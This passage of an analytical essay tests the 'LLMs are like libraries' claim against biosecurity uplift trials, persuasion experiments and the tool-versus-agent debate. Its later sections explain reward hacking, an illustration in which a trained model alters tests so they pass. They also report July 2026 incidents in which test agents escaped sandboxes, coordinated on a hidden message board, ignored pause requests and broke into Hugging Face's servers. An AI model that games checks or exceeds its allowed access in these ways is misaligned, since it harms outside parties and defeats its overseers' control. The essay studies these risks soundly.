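Some of the library comparison therefore holds for every chatbot. Its answers depend on earlier authors whom somebody selected, and they reflect the biases of both the authors and the selectors. Developers have to add a way to show where the answers come from, and in the 2025 tests they had done so badly, sometimes with links that led nowhere. Even when the links are good, there is no stable record of the answers. Pew's researchers had to repeat their volunteers' March searches in April to collect the summaries, and they warn that summaries can change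 between searches, so some of the text they analysed may differ from what the volunteers had read.

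## Whether a chatbot adds anything to what a search engine already gives

A gardener loses something when a chatbot can't show her where its advice came from, but someone who wants to make a weapon probably won't mind as long as the advice works. People who compare LLMs with libraries offer the reassurance that the chatbot makes no difference in his case, because he could have found the same thing in a library or with a search engine.

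Yann LeCun gave the best-known version of this reply in January 2024. He was then chief AI scientist at Meta, which let anyone download its most powerful LLMs, and TIME asked him why he was sure people wouldn't misuse them. Current systems, he said, "can't invent new things". They roughly repeat the public data they were trained on, "which means you can get it from Google". He cited a new report from RAND, an American research institute, which he took to show that LLMs don't make it any easier to plan a biological weapons attack.

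### The argument at full strength

LeCun was speaking off the cuff, and there is a stronger version of his argument. A model trained on public text contains no secret information, and anyone determined enough to try to make a weapon will also put up with a few weeks of searching. Lack of information probably isn't what stops them either, since they also need materials, equipment, practical skill and a way to avoid being noticed. If all this is right, restricting LLMs would delay a criminal somewhat and deprive everyone else of a useful source of advice.

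LeCun made the claim only about the systems of the time, and called future systems "a different story". He expected them to help science and medicine, and he wanted developers to release them openly so that progress would be fast and "the bad guys always trail behind".

LeCun had a separate argument against the fear that AI would take over of its own accord. He said that intelligence doesn't bring a wish to dominate, and that people evolved that wish because they are a social species with hierarchies, whereas orangutans, which aren't social, lack it. He added that people will set the goals of AI systems and would be stupid to include domination. When the interviewer asked what would happen if somebody did, LeCun answered that better AIs would stop the bad one, as police and armies stop bad people. This argument doesn't depend on whether the models' knowledge is public, and the claim that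 chatbots only repeat public information can't show that AI systems will never pursue goals nobody intended.

In June 2026 LeCun, who had left Meta and started a company, returned to the subject in a speech at UN Open Source Week. *On the importance of Open Source AI* (Belshaw, 2026) includes an unofficial transcript. LeCun compared limiting access to AI on security grounds with limiting the printing press in the fifteenth century, which he thought close to "medieval obscurantism", and Belshaw agrees that the fears are overblown. LeCun still described LLMs as good at storing knowledge and repeating it on request, but he now made an exception for coding and mathematics. There, he said, they can invent new things "a little bit", because a computer can check a new program or theorem automatically.

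In the speech, LeCun gave attacks on computers and recipes for biological weapons as two examples of dangers he considered overstated. But breaking into a computer is largely a matter of code, where, by his own account, LLMs can go beyond what they have read. His argument is better suited to biology, where results take longer to check.

A fact about biology may be public because a journal has published it, but a beginner may still not know which words to search for or which of two contradictory pages to believe. Whether an LLM adds anything therefore depends on what people can do with it that they couldn't do without it, which researchers can test.

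### Measuring against what people already have

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) defines marginal risk as the extra risk that a model brings to society beyond some reference point, such as web search or another existing technology. The paper is about open-weight models, which a developer can't take back after release.

The method has six steps. An analyst first names the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources. She then describes how much of it already happens without open models and what defences exist. Next, she looks for evidence of added risk and considers how easily defenders could adapt. Finally, she states her assumptions and uncertainties.

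Two of Kapoor and colleagues' worked examples show why the steps matter. They judged that open models added little risk in hacking, because hackers have long had automatic tools for finding weaknesses in software, and defenders use the same tools and can improve them with LLMs. But they found that open image models added considerable risk, even though people were already using Photoshop to fake sexual images of real people. Anyone can tune an open model to produce images of a particular person, people without any skill can then use it, and this has already harmed people. In both cases the ability existed before the models, so we can't tell whether a model adds risk just by checking whether people could already do the same thing without it.

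Their reassuring conclusion about hacking dates from February 2024. They warned that it depended on defenders continuing to have better access to the best tools, and on improving models not changing the balance between attackers and defenders much.

Kapoor and colleagues also examined seven earlier studies of misuse and found that six left out part of the analysis, so those six couldn't by themselves show any added risk. This is a fair criticism of the people raising alarms, but it doesn't help LeCun much, because the missing comparisons could have shown added risk or none. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (November 2026) also criticizes most evaluations for still not systematically comparing models with what is already available.

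Comparing each new model only with its predecessor can hide a growing risk. If each model makes some dangerous project 10% more likely to succeed than the previous model did, each one looks nearly harmless. After eight releases, though, the project is about 2.1 times (1.1⁸) as likely to succeed as it was at the start. Comparing every model with plain web search avoids this problem.

The method's designers admit that it doesn't weigh risks against benefits and can't deal with dangers that nobody has thought of. A footnote also excludes "speculative AI takeover scenarios", so a finding of low marginal risk is about what people might do with a model and has no bearing on whether the model could become dangerous on its own.

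### The first trials

The RAND study that LeCun cited asked 36 people, from biologists to novices, to plan a biological attack on paper. Some used one of two LLMs and others had only the internet. People with one LLM scored slightly lower than the internet group and people with the other scored slightly higher, but neither difference was large enough to rule out chance. The novices' plans were so flawed that they would almost certainly have failed.

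LeCun's summary, that LLMs don't make planning an attack easier, goes further than RAND's study supports. A trial of 36 people can easily miss a moderate benefit. Some participants also struggled because the chatbots refused to help, which reflects the companies' safeguards rather than the limits of public text. RAND also didn't test LeCun's explanation that models only repeat what they were trained on.

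OpenAI ran a larger trial at about the same time with 50 PhD-level experts and 50 students, using a research version of GPT-4 that refused fewer requests. Compared with the internet alone, GPT-4 improved the accuracy of the experts' answers by 0.88 points out of 10 and the students' by 0.25, but these gains weren't statistically significant either. Kapoor and colleagues cite both trials and add that access to information might not be a major barrier to such attacks anyway. This is the strongest point in the "already public" argument, but neither trial could test it because participants didn't have to make anything.

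### Eight weeks in a laboratory

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether LLMs help novices with biology beyond what the internet already offers. They recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group had only the internet, and the other also had the leading LLMs from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, with the filters that block dangerous requests switched off.

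Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked through five laboratory tasks that together resemble the work of making a virus. They received safety training, a list of goals, and an inventory that included materials they didn't need, but no instruction in how to do the tasks. The staff who assessed the results didn't know which group had produced them. The main question was how many participants would complete all three tasks in the core sequence.

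| Outcome | Internet and LLMs (77 people) | Internet only (76 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the core sequence | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Completed one core task, growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Completed that task, among people who attended nearly every session | 79.7% | 62.5% |

The first row reflects four people finishing in one group and five in the other, so the trial found no sign that LLMs helped people finish. But Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without LLMs and 40% with them, and hardly anyone finished. With so few successes, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect even if LLMs had doubled the odds of finishing.

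The rest of the evidence slightly favours the LLMs. People who had them started more tasks, got further, and were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. They also succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. After the trial, the researchers pooled all five tasks and estimated that LLMs multiply the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4. The plausible range runs from 0.74, which would mean that LLMs reduce the chance of success, to 2.62.

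The participants' behaviour helps explain why the gains were small. For one task, the models often recommended the wrong materials. The LLM group placed its first orders sooner but asked for the right materials about as often as the internet group. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource. Over the weeks, the internet group became more convinced that an LLM would have helped them, while the LLM group became less impressed with LLMs.

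One of the trial's organisers, writing for METR (2026), which tests what AI systems can do, reports that the result surprised most experts and led several people to lower their estimates of the risk somewhat. OpenAI's o3 had already outscored 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. A forecasting survey run alongside the trial had predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the LLM group would finish.

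### Novices at a computer

Also in February 2026, researchers at Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI companies, and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, published *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight et al., 2026), a trial with a very different result. They gave 57 novices difficult biology problems that they could solve at a desk, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten had no science background and answered written questions, alternating between working with and without LLMs. The other 47 had scientific or technical training and could write code. Most did a single task, either with or without LLMs.

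Novices with only the internet were right about 5% of the time, and those with LLMs more than 17% of the time. The paper describes this as 4.16 times more accurate, and *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review from September, repeats the figure. But 4.16 is a ratio of odds, and the odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen:

$$\frac{p}{1-p}=4.16\times\frac{0.05}{0.95}\approx 0.219,\qquad p\approx 0.18$$

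So the novices with LLMs were right about three and a half times as often, which is still a large gain.

Zhang and colleagues had experts' scores for four tests, and novices with LLMs beat the experts on three of them. On one set of virology questions, novices with LLMs scored 28%, experts 22%, and novices with only the internet 5%. The comparison with the experts favors the novices, because the experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and the novices had ample time. The LLMs often scored higher alone than the novices did with their help, so at least some novices were rejecting good advice or failing to get it.

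On one long task, LLMs didn't help. The researchers had given everyone the published paper that described the method behind it, and the internet group scored 58% against the LLM group's 53%, a difference that could be chance. Zhang and colleagues suspect that supplying the paper turned a search problem into a reading problem. (They also left out part of the instructions by mistake, and some models refused to help, so the result is less clear than it might be.)

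If their suspicion is right, LeCun's argument holds for people who already have the right document. The novices on the other seven sets of tasks didn't have such a document, and they hardly ever found the answer, even with Google and plenty of time.

### Why the two results differ

The laboratory tasks needed manual skill as well as knowledge. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a report on a small pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, defines real uplift as an increase in what a beginner can do, and treats lack of skill as a more common barrier than lack of knowledge. It may be easier to learn to handle cells by watching someone do it than by reading a paragraph, which would explain the votes for YouTube.

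LeCun made a similar point to TIME when he said that most human knowledge "is not expressed in text". He was arguing that LLMs are far from human intelligence, but the remark predicts Hong and colleagues' result better than his line about Google does. If the missing knowledge was never on the web, neither a search engine nor an LLM could supply it in words.

The two trials also measured success differently. Zhang and colleagues scored answers to separate problems, while Hong and colleagues' main measure required the same person to succeed three times. Suppose a beginner has a 40% chance at each of three independent tasks, and an LLM raises it to 48%. The chance of completing all three rises from 6.4% (0.4³) to 11.1% (0.48³). An ordinary statistical test would need well over 500 people in each group to detect that difference reliably, and Hong and colleagues had about 76 per group.

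*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* calls the evidence on laboratory work mixed and concludes that LLMs may help substantially more with digital analysis than with physical work. Both trials fit that conclusion. The claim that an LLM adds nothing to a search engine looks wrong for written and computational problems. LLMs of mid-2025 probably helped beginners a little with laboratory work, but nobody has shown that they helped anyone complete it.

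Those models are now old, and nobody seems to have published a laboratory trial of similar size with newer ones. The companies themselves have run most of the more recent trials. Anthropic's 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, its report on the model's abilities and risks, describes a trial of planning tasks with PhD-level biologists. Those with the model scored 0.64 out of 1, against 0.37 for those with only the internet, and even the best plans weren't fully workable. The company was testing its own product, on paper, with a few dozen people, but the result suggests that experts gain too, as OpenAI's trial had hinted. The organiser who wrote for METR wants trials of expert teams to begin soon, although experts are harder to recruit and success at new research is harder to define.

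### Persuading people who didn't ask

In all these trials the user wants the model's help. An LLM can also be used to persuade the user, and a card catalogue does nothing comparable. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 6,923 people recruited online. Most of the researchers were at Oxford or the UK's AI Security Institute.

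Each person rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text message for about 14 minutes, and then rated it again. Their partner was either an AI model or a human trying to persuade them, and they weren't told which. A control group chatted with an AI about something that wasn't political. The human persuaders included debaters, four of them world champions, who helped choose the topics, had three weeks' notice, and were paid for about eight hours of preparation. The best four persuaders in each human group, except the ordinary online workers, won prizes of up to £1,000.

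| Human persuaders | How far they moved opinion (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 87 top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The researchers then let 43 of the debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them, and showed them what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. The debaters wrote more and made about 50% more factual claims than before. Their results improved by only a point, which could have been chance, and AI still led by about four points.

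The gap did close when the researchers held the AI to human speed and length. It normally replied in under a second with almost 300 words, whereas debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. Under these limits, the AI tied with the coached debaters, and the number of checkable claims it made per conversation fell from about 37 to 12. Across all the groups, human and AI, the number of claims predicted persuasive effect very closely. Inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones, and people mostly could not tell which they had been given.

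In a final experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. Compared with the control group, the canvassers increased donations by about 7 pence per person and the AI by 21 pence.

Most of the change in opinion didn't last. In a follow-up five to ten months later, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect was no longer detectable. The effect on donations had disappeared too. The participants were also paid to have a long conversation, which a campaign would find hard to arrange with voters.

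These experiments compare AI with people, so they don't show that it beats a search engine. No group spent the 14 minutes reading web pages or a leaflet, either of which could also contain 37 claims. AI and search engines may inform people equally well. Hackenburg and colleagues cite another 2026 study whose title reports that conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as people's own internet searches. But a search engine answers a query with pages from several sides, while the AI in these experiments had instructions to argue for one side and answered each objection as it came. Its closest existing equivalent is a canvasser. The marginal risk therefore depends on whom the AI replaces, and Hackenburg and colleagues point out that much ordinary political advocacy is already selective or misleading. It also depends on scale, since a campaign can hire only so many canvassers,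 while software can hold a great many conversations at once.

### What a search engine leaves to the reader

A gardener who searches for advice on planting in heavy clay exposed to road salt might find pages about salt on sandy coasts and pages about clay without salt, and have to combine the advice herself. A chatbot can combine it for her, look at a photograph of her flower bed, and explain unfamiliar terms. It can also tell her that she has misread a page or planted the wrong thing, which a search engine can't do.

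Much of the gain in Zhang and colleagues' trial may have come from correcting mistakes. In their automated analysis of the novices' written answers, corrections of major errors were about 37 percentage points more common with LLMs, though the margin of error was wide. Access to LLMs didn't significantly change how often people did independent research. Only 12% of participants named error detection as the most useful kind of help, so people may not notice how much they gain from it.

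The model can also introduce mistakes. The laboratory novices who ordered the wrong materials had no way of knowing the advice was bad, and Hong and colleagues think experts would be better at spotting it. The results of such trials depend on the user's skill as well as the model. Two in five participants with LLMs never uploaded pictures, which might have helped them troubleshoot, so the trial may understate what a practised user could get from the same software.

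The search engine baseline is also changing, because an answer from Google may well be written by an LLM now. To keep LLMs out of their internet groups, Hong and colleagues had to block Google's AI summaries, and Zhang and colleagues had participants use a search setting that omits the summaries.

LLMs also change faster than researchers can test them. The laboratory trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year to prepare and run, and companies released four new frontier models during its eight weeks. The METR post proposes trials about twice a year, with quicker tests in between. LeCun's remark about future systems was a sensible precaution, but it means someone has to keep repeating the comparison, because a result from mid-2025 is weak evidence about a model released a year later.

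The trials so far also assume that a person does the work after reading the answer. *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, from the AI governance research institute GovAI, warns that LLM agents can increasingly carry out some biological design work themselves, and that experts can use them to test far more designs than before. A search engine can find a description of such work, but somebody still has to do it. To test that difference, a trial would have to give one group software that carries out the steps, and measure what the software finished as well as what the people learned.

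## Whether AI systems act on their own, as catalogues do not

People were arguing about software that carries out its own plans well before LLMs existed. In 2012 the charity evaluator GiveWell decided not to recommend the Singularity Institute, a small charity that worked on the dangers of advanced AI. One reason Holden Karnofsky (2012) gave in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* was that the institute had neglected the difference between a tool and an agent, which is close to the difference between a card catalogue and software that orders the plants.

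### The Google Maps proposal

Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores routes by distance and likely traffic and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes that route can change the settings, and the program has no reason to trick her because it has no goal of getting her to do anything. Karnofsky described each of the two kinds of software as a short set of instructions.

| | Tool | Agent |
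|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | Calculate which action would do best on some measure, given the data | The same |
| Step 2 | Explain the result to a person, with likely side effects and alternatives | Carry out the action |

He thought programmers could separate these steps in nearly all modern software, so they could always choose the tool's version of step 2. He expected even an AI far more intelligent than people to work this way by default. But he put the chance of disaster above 90% if somebody launched an all-powerful agent, even if its designers had done their best to give it friendly goals.

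Some people had told Karnofsky that rival teams would build agents anyway, to gain power quickly. He answered that a programmer who did this would be ignoring the ordinary rule against letting a computer act before you are sure of it. Such a programmer wouldn't apply the institute's theory of friendly goals either, so the remedy was security measures that prevent people from launching unsafe agents.

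Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had co-founded the institute, replied that the tool's second step is harder than it sounds in English. A program that explains its plan has to choose among many possible explanations, so somebody must define what makes one better than another. Suppose the gardener's software scores its explanations by how well her garden turns out. If she ignores honest warnings about hydrangeas, a lie that the nursery has sold out of them will score higher. Yudkowsky also doubted that people could check the advice. A chess computer's reason for a move is a tree of billions of positions, and a program might propose a stretch of DNA as a cancer treatment when nobody could confirm that it would work.

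He also disputed the claim about ordinary software. Cars adjust their own fuel mix, factory robots move without a person's approval, and trading programs buy and sell in microseconds. He argued that people notice the programs that talk to them, but that these are a small part of all software.

By 2016 Karnofsky was advocating work on AI risk. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) recalled having assumed that experts had strong reasons for not worrying, and that the difference between tools and agents was probably one of them. After getting to know the field, he concluded that nobody could yet claim the relevant expertise. His view of the experts had changed more than his view of the difference between tools and agents.

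### Why tools turn into agents

The pseudonymous essayist Gwern Branwen, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, argued that a ban on acting wouldn't last, because agents are more useful. Part of his argument is about speed. If a person accounts for a share *h* of the time a job takes, and software speeds up the rest by a factor *s*, the whole job speeds up by

$$\frac{1}{h+(1-h)/s}$$

If a person accounts for a fraction *h* of the delay in a system, faster software can never make the whole system more than 1/*h* times as fast. In Gwern's example, a trading system in which a person accounts for half the delay can never run more than twice as fast, but a competitor who removes the person doesn't have this limit. Keeping the human check therefore sacrifices more potential speed as the software improves.

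People may also stop being a useful check on AI systems. In "advanced chess", where a person and a computer play as a team, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the computer to catch blunders. Later, players mostly picked among moves that several programs suggested. According to Gwern, human mistakes, some as trivial as a slip of the mouse, increasingly decided games from about 2007.

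Gwern also argues that acting makes software more intelligent. A program that can choose which page to read next, or which experiment to run, learns more from the same effort than one limited to what its users supply. He adds a short proof that the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool, because an agent can always choose only to talk, which makes it a tool. The proof assumes that the agent has learned when acting doesn't help. It also leaves out the harm an agent's mistakes can do, and Gwern accepts that laws and fear of rare disasters may slow adoption.

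Even Google Maps affects the world more than Karnofsky suggested. Gwern points out that large numbers of drivers follow its directions, which shifts traffic and can make an area worse to drive in. Software can change a city without taking any action itself, as long as people follow its recommendations.

Gwern's commercial prediction has held up best so far. ChatGPT started in 2022 as a tool in Karnofsky's sense, since it displayed text and left the rest to the user, and companies now sell agents built on the same kind of model. Karnofsky was right that the steps can be separated, since anyone can turn an agent back into a tool by removing the program that runs its commands. But he expected developers to mostly leave that program out, and they have not, probably because users like the gardener want the plants and not just a list of nurseries.

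Gwern's claim about intelligence is harder to judge, because pretraining, which involves no acting, still takes most of the computing power. Yudkowsky's worry about checking has proved justified in some cases but not others. Mathematicians are struggling through OpenAI's October manuscripts, but a small program can check a Lean proof that no person could read.

Karnofsky and Yudkowsky both pictured software that calculates which action scores best on a defined measure, whereas LLMs learned most of what they know by predicting text. Gwern writes that the idea that a tool might contain a dangerous planner seemed mostly theoretical to him until he saw how well GPT-3, which OpenAI had trained only to predict text, could imitate agents.

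### What changes when developers reward results

The strongest technical reason to doubt the catalogue comparison comes from post-training. Pretraining fits the model to text that people wrote, whereas reinforcement learning scores the model's own outputs. With *c* for the prompt and *y* for the output, as in the maximum-likelihood formula, and *R* for the score, or reward, the two objectives are

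$$\text{pretraining: }\ \max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\text{human text}}\big[\log p_\theta(y\mid c)\big]$$

$$\text{reinforcement learning: }\ \max_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\theta}\big[R(c,y)\big]$$

The symbol 𝔼 stands for an average, which is taken over what people wrote in the first line. In the second line it is taken over what the model produces, and nothing in that line refers to human text.

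In the sea holly example, the best model under the first objective outputs "clay" 30% of the time, because 30% of the answers in the training text were "clay". If the reward is 1 when the plant survives, and it survives only in sand, the best model under the second objective always outputs "sand". Here the reward moves the model from repeating common opinion towards giving the correct answer.

It can also have the opposite effect. Suppose a programmer reports that her code fails an automatic test. In the training text, 60% of people's replies to such a report ask for details, 39% attempt a real repair, and 1% alter the test so that it always passes. Attempted repairs work 60% of the time, altering the test always works, and the reward is 1 whenever the test passes.

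In practice developers often subtract a penalty for moving too far from the pretrained model, whose strength is a number β. The best distribution is then the pretrained one, *p*₀, with each output's probability multiplied by a factor that grows with its reward:

$$p^{*}(y\mid c)\ \propto\ p_0(y\mid c)\,e^{R(c,y)/\beta}$$

| Training objective | Asks for details | Attempts a repair | Alters the test | Test passes |
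|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match human text | 60% | 39% | 1% | 24% |
| Reward with a strong penalty (β = 0.2) | 6% | 79% | 15% | 62% |
| Reward with a weaker penalty (β = 0.1) | 0.2% | 42% | 58% | 83% |
| Reward alone | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

The reward mostly turns a model that asks questions into one that repairs code, as the developers wanted, if the penalty is strong. With a weaker penalty, the model most often does something that almost nobody in the training text did. AI researchers call this reward hacking.

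Shalizi's account covers some of this. In a footnote, he describes "tilting" the distribution of the training text to get particular effects, and the formula above is exactly such a tilt. But a card catalogue has no equivalent of the last column. With an agent, *y* can be a long series of commands, and the reward may come only at the end. Training then makes whatever series earned the reward more likely, including steps that nobody had intended or written down.

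### How long a task software can finish

METR measures how long a task AI systems can complete. It times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, gives the same tasks to each model, and fits a curve of the model's success rate against the human time. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which its fitted success rate is 50%. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gave 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 (March 2023) and 214 minutes for GPT-5 (August 2025). By May 2026, METR's chart put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more.

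METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so its chart can no longer distinguish the strongest models from one another. In March 2026 it also corrected an assumption in its method, which lowered recent figures by up to 20%. A model with a 16-hour horizon has an even chance of finishing a task that takes a skilled person two working days. This doesn't mean that the model runs for 16 hours or that anyone should leave it unsupervised for that long.

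The trend still fits poorly with the comparison to a catalogue, which completes no tasks of any length. But METR sets all the tasks, so a long horizon is evidence that software can persist with a goal someone else gave it, and little evidence about whether it would adopt a different goal while working.

### The tests that reached real companies

In July 2026 a group of AI agents left a test and broke into another company's computers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the developer's account. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a hacking test in which an agent has to exploit a software flaw to retrieve a hidden string of characters, called a flag. To find out what the models could do, OpenAI ran them with weaker safeguards than its public products have. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access.

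The agents got around both restrictions. From 11 July they broke into servers belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and obtained a limited amount of private data. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. By then the agents had also gained full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters.

Three outside investigators, two from METR and one from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' messages and written reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found an unsanctioned message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Agents that looked for ways to cheat had usually received a task that was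 unintentionally impossible. OpenAI adds that 198 of the test's 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models, and that 93% of the tasks mentioned on the board were among those 198.

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the right flags, and they could have passed the test by handing them in. But some had read the published description of the test and concluded that the scorer would also check whether they had found the flag in the intended way. OpenAI's scorer had no such check, so the agents gained nothing on the test by breaking into Hugging Face. METR thinks the attack was mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked, while OpenAI puts more weight on agents looking up solutions online.

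METR lists several limits of its outside investigation. It covered about a week of activity and left out the earlier incidents during training. OpenAI could remove non-public information, although METR says that nothing important to its conclusions was removed without a note. The investigators gave much of the reading of over a thousand very long transcripts to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. They also didn't check the claims in OpenAI's own report. Even so, the main facts don't depend on OpenAI's word alone, because Hugging Face found the break-in on its own systems.

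Anthropic disclosed similar incidents on 30 July. According to Anadolu Agency, three of its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests, the earliest in April, and code from one of the models had run on 15 outside systems. The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies.

The Press Trust of India reported that on 20 September an agent in an OpenAI training run got past internet restrictions and asked an outside chatbot questions, and that OpenAI then stopped the run. Later that month, The Next Web described tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in which a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra, with its cyber safeguards off, attacked targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. All the targets were simulated, and the public version of Astra has the safeguards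 on.

### What the catalogue side can say

The July messages give some support to Shalizi's claim that agent-like output is only conditioned text. Agents called themselves a "swarm" and a "collective", posted in capitals, and waited for one another to write GO, like characters in a film about hackers. If that were the whole explanation, the behaviour should depend on the prompt and the stories in the training text, and rewording the task might well remove it.

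On Shalizi's account, attempts to probe the test equipment and search for hidden files shouldn't become steadily more common as developers train on rewards. But OpenAI found that they did become more common over a training run that contributed to the model, and that the training then reinforced them. Shalizi could correctly reply that reinforcement learning had shifted the distribution of the model's outputs towards what earned rewards, but his account would then lead to the same prediction as his opponents'.

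Shalizi's remark about thermostats needs a similar adjustment. A thermostat has a goal in the thin sense that it compares the temperature with a setting and acts to close the gap. An LLM alone does nothing like this. In another footnote, Shalizi half-jokes that its only goal might be to forget the prompt and go on sampling forever from its long-run distribution. But a system that combines an LLM with a program that runs its commands and returns the results does compare and correct. If a test fails, the system tries a different command, and it continues until the test passes or somebody stops it. His claim may therefore be right about the model but wrong about the product.

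Another reply grants that such systems act, and denies that they act consistently enough to pursue anything for long. Hägele and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, split models' errors into two parts. Suppose the gardener sets a limit of £40 and one assistant always spends £50, while another spends £30 half the time and £50 the other half. Both are £10 out every time. But the first assistant's error is all bias, a steady push in one direction, and the second's is all variance, because its average is exactly right. The standard formula is

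$$\text{average squared error}=\text{bias}^2+\text{variance}$$

Hägele and colleagues use "incoherence" to mean the share of total error that comes from variance. The first assistant scores 0% and the second 100%. Across the tasks and models they tested, incoherence rose as models reasoned for longer. They expect future AI failures to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

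The July incident partly fits this prediction. OpenAI describes the swarm as less than "a perfectly coherent intelligence", with agents blocking one another's work and ignoring requests to pause. The agents' theory about the scorer was wrong, and none of them found out. But several hundred agents also stuck to one project for more than a day, divided the labour, and achieved things that METR thinks no agent could have done alone.

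The number of agents may explain some of the difference. Averaging the answers of eight assistants whose errors are independent cuts the variance to an eighth and leaves the bias unchanged. Agents on a message board don't average their work, but they can keep what succeeded and drop the rest, which may have a similar effect. A finding about single models could therefore be correct and still be a poor guide to how hundreds behave in contact with one another. An erratic system is still unsafe if it has access to other people's servers. Hägele and colleagues compare such failures to industrial accidents, which can kill people.

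### Whether agency belongs to the machine

Timaite and Castelle reject the terms of the dispute in *Agents without Agency* (2025). Drawing on sociology and linguistic anthropology, they argue that agency is something people attribute to one another, not something an individual has in large or small amounts, and that the attribution changes with the observer and the setting. Some languages mark it in their grammar, so that "the boy" takes a different form in "the boy threw the rock" than in "the boy fell". This gives researchers a record of who counts as an active participant, and when. On this view it is nonsense to say that AI models have "increasing agency", and the useful question is when people begin to treat software as an agent that can answer for what it does.

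They also suspect that companies call their products agents because this makes it easier to shift blame from staff to the product. If so, companies should tend to blame the product after an accident. OpenAI did write that AI agents can now take dangerous actions "that no human directed", but the same document also describes OpenAI's own failures at some length, so the prediction is only partly right here.

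The theory does not predict whether the software will enter a stranger's server. METR can count the systems that did so, or measure the length of the tasks they complete, without settling what should be called an "agent". Timaite and Castelle are more persuasive about responsibility, which does depend on how people treat one another and cannot be assigned by measuring a model.

The plainest reply to their point is that people built these systems, connected them and switched them on. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were escaping their test environments. In late May, an internal team had seen an agent using a message board. On 5 July the company opened a security incident, and it later rebuilt the affected service and restarted the tests, but the managers in charge didn't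 know what the messages meant. People also chose the weaker safeguards and the impossible tasks, even if they didn't know the tasks were impossible.

If this reply is correct, better engineering and firmer rules would prevent most such incidents, and they probably would. Anthropic's wrongly configured tests support this. Karnofsky earlier gave the same answer about races for power, arguing that the people who launch agents are the ones to control.

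People build and install card catalogues, as they do AI systems. If a careless librarian leaves the drawers unlocked and the building open all weekend, the cards will still be where she left them on Monday unless another person has moved them. OpenAI's staff made the mistakes that let the agents out, but nobody there chose Hugging Face as a target. People are responsible in both cases, but only the AI agents acted on their own.

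### Whether harm needs real goals

OpenAI's agents took credentials and private data from a company that had nothing to do with the test, though they may have acted without malice. Fortune (2026) reports two remarks that might reassure people who fear a hostile AI. OpenAI said its models had acted only "in pursuit of solving the evaluation problem". Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who worked on its review of the attack, said the agent he had studied "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously.

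So a program can do damage on this scale without having goals in the philosopher's sense. This one only had to keep trying, have some way out to the internet, and meet no check it couldn't get round. The agents sometimes wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, then went ahead a few lines later. The harm to Hugging Face was the same whether or not they believed what they wrote.

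It might matter for larger harms. To keep lasting control of anything important, software would have to pursue the same aim for a long time while people tried to stop it, and the July agents' aims kept changing. Some dropped their own tasks to gather whatever might be useful to the group, and others took up goals from messages. OpenAI describes one agent that paused, reasoning that it shouldn't harm a real company, until another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Aims that change with the latest message are weak evidence of a lasting goal, but they also raise the worry that someone with bad intentions could redirect the agents by sending a message.

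Testing whether the agents' behaviour changes with what counts as success would be more useful here than defining "real" goals. The agents kept going after they had the flags because they expected a second check. Investigators could rerun the test in a properly sealed copy and truthfully tell the agents that the scorer looks only at the flag. Nearly all of them should then hand in the flag and stop if they had been pursuing a passing score, whereas many should carry on if they had been continuing a story about hackers.

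## What earlier alarms about writing, print and search engines show

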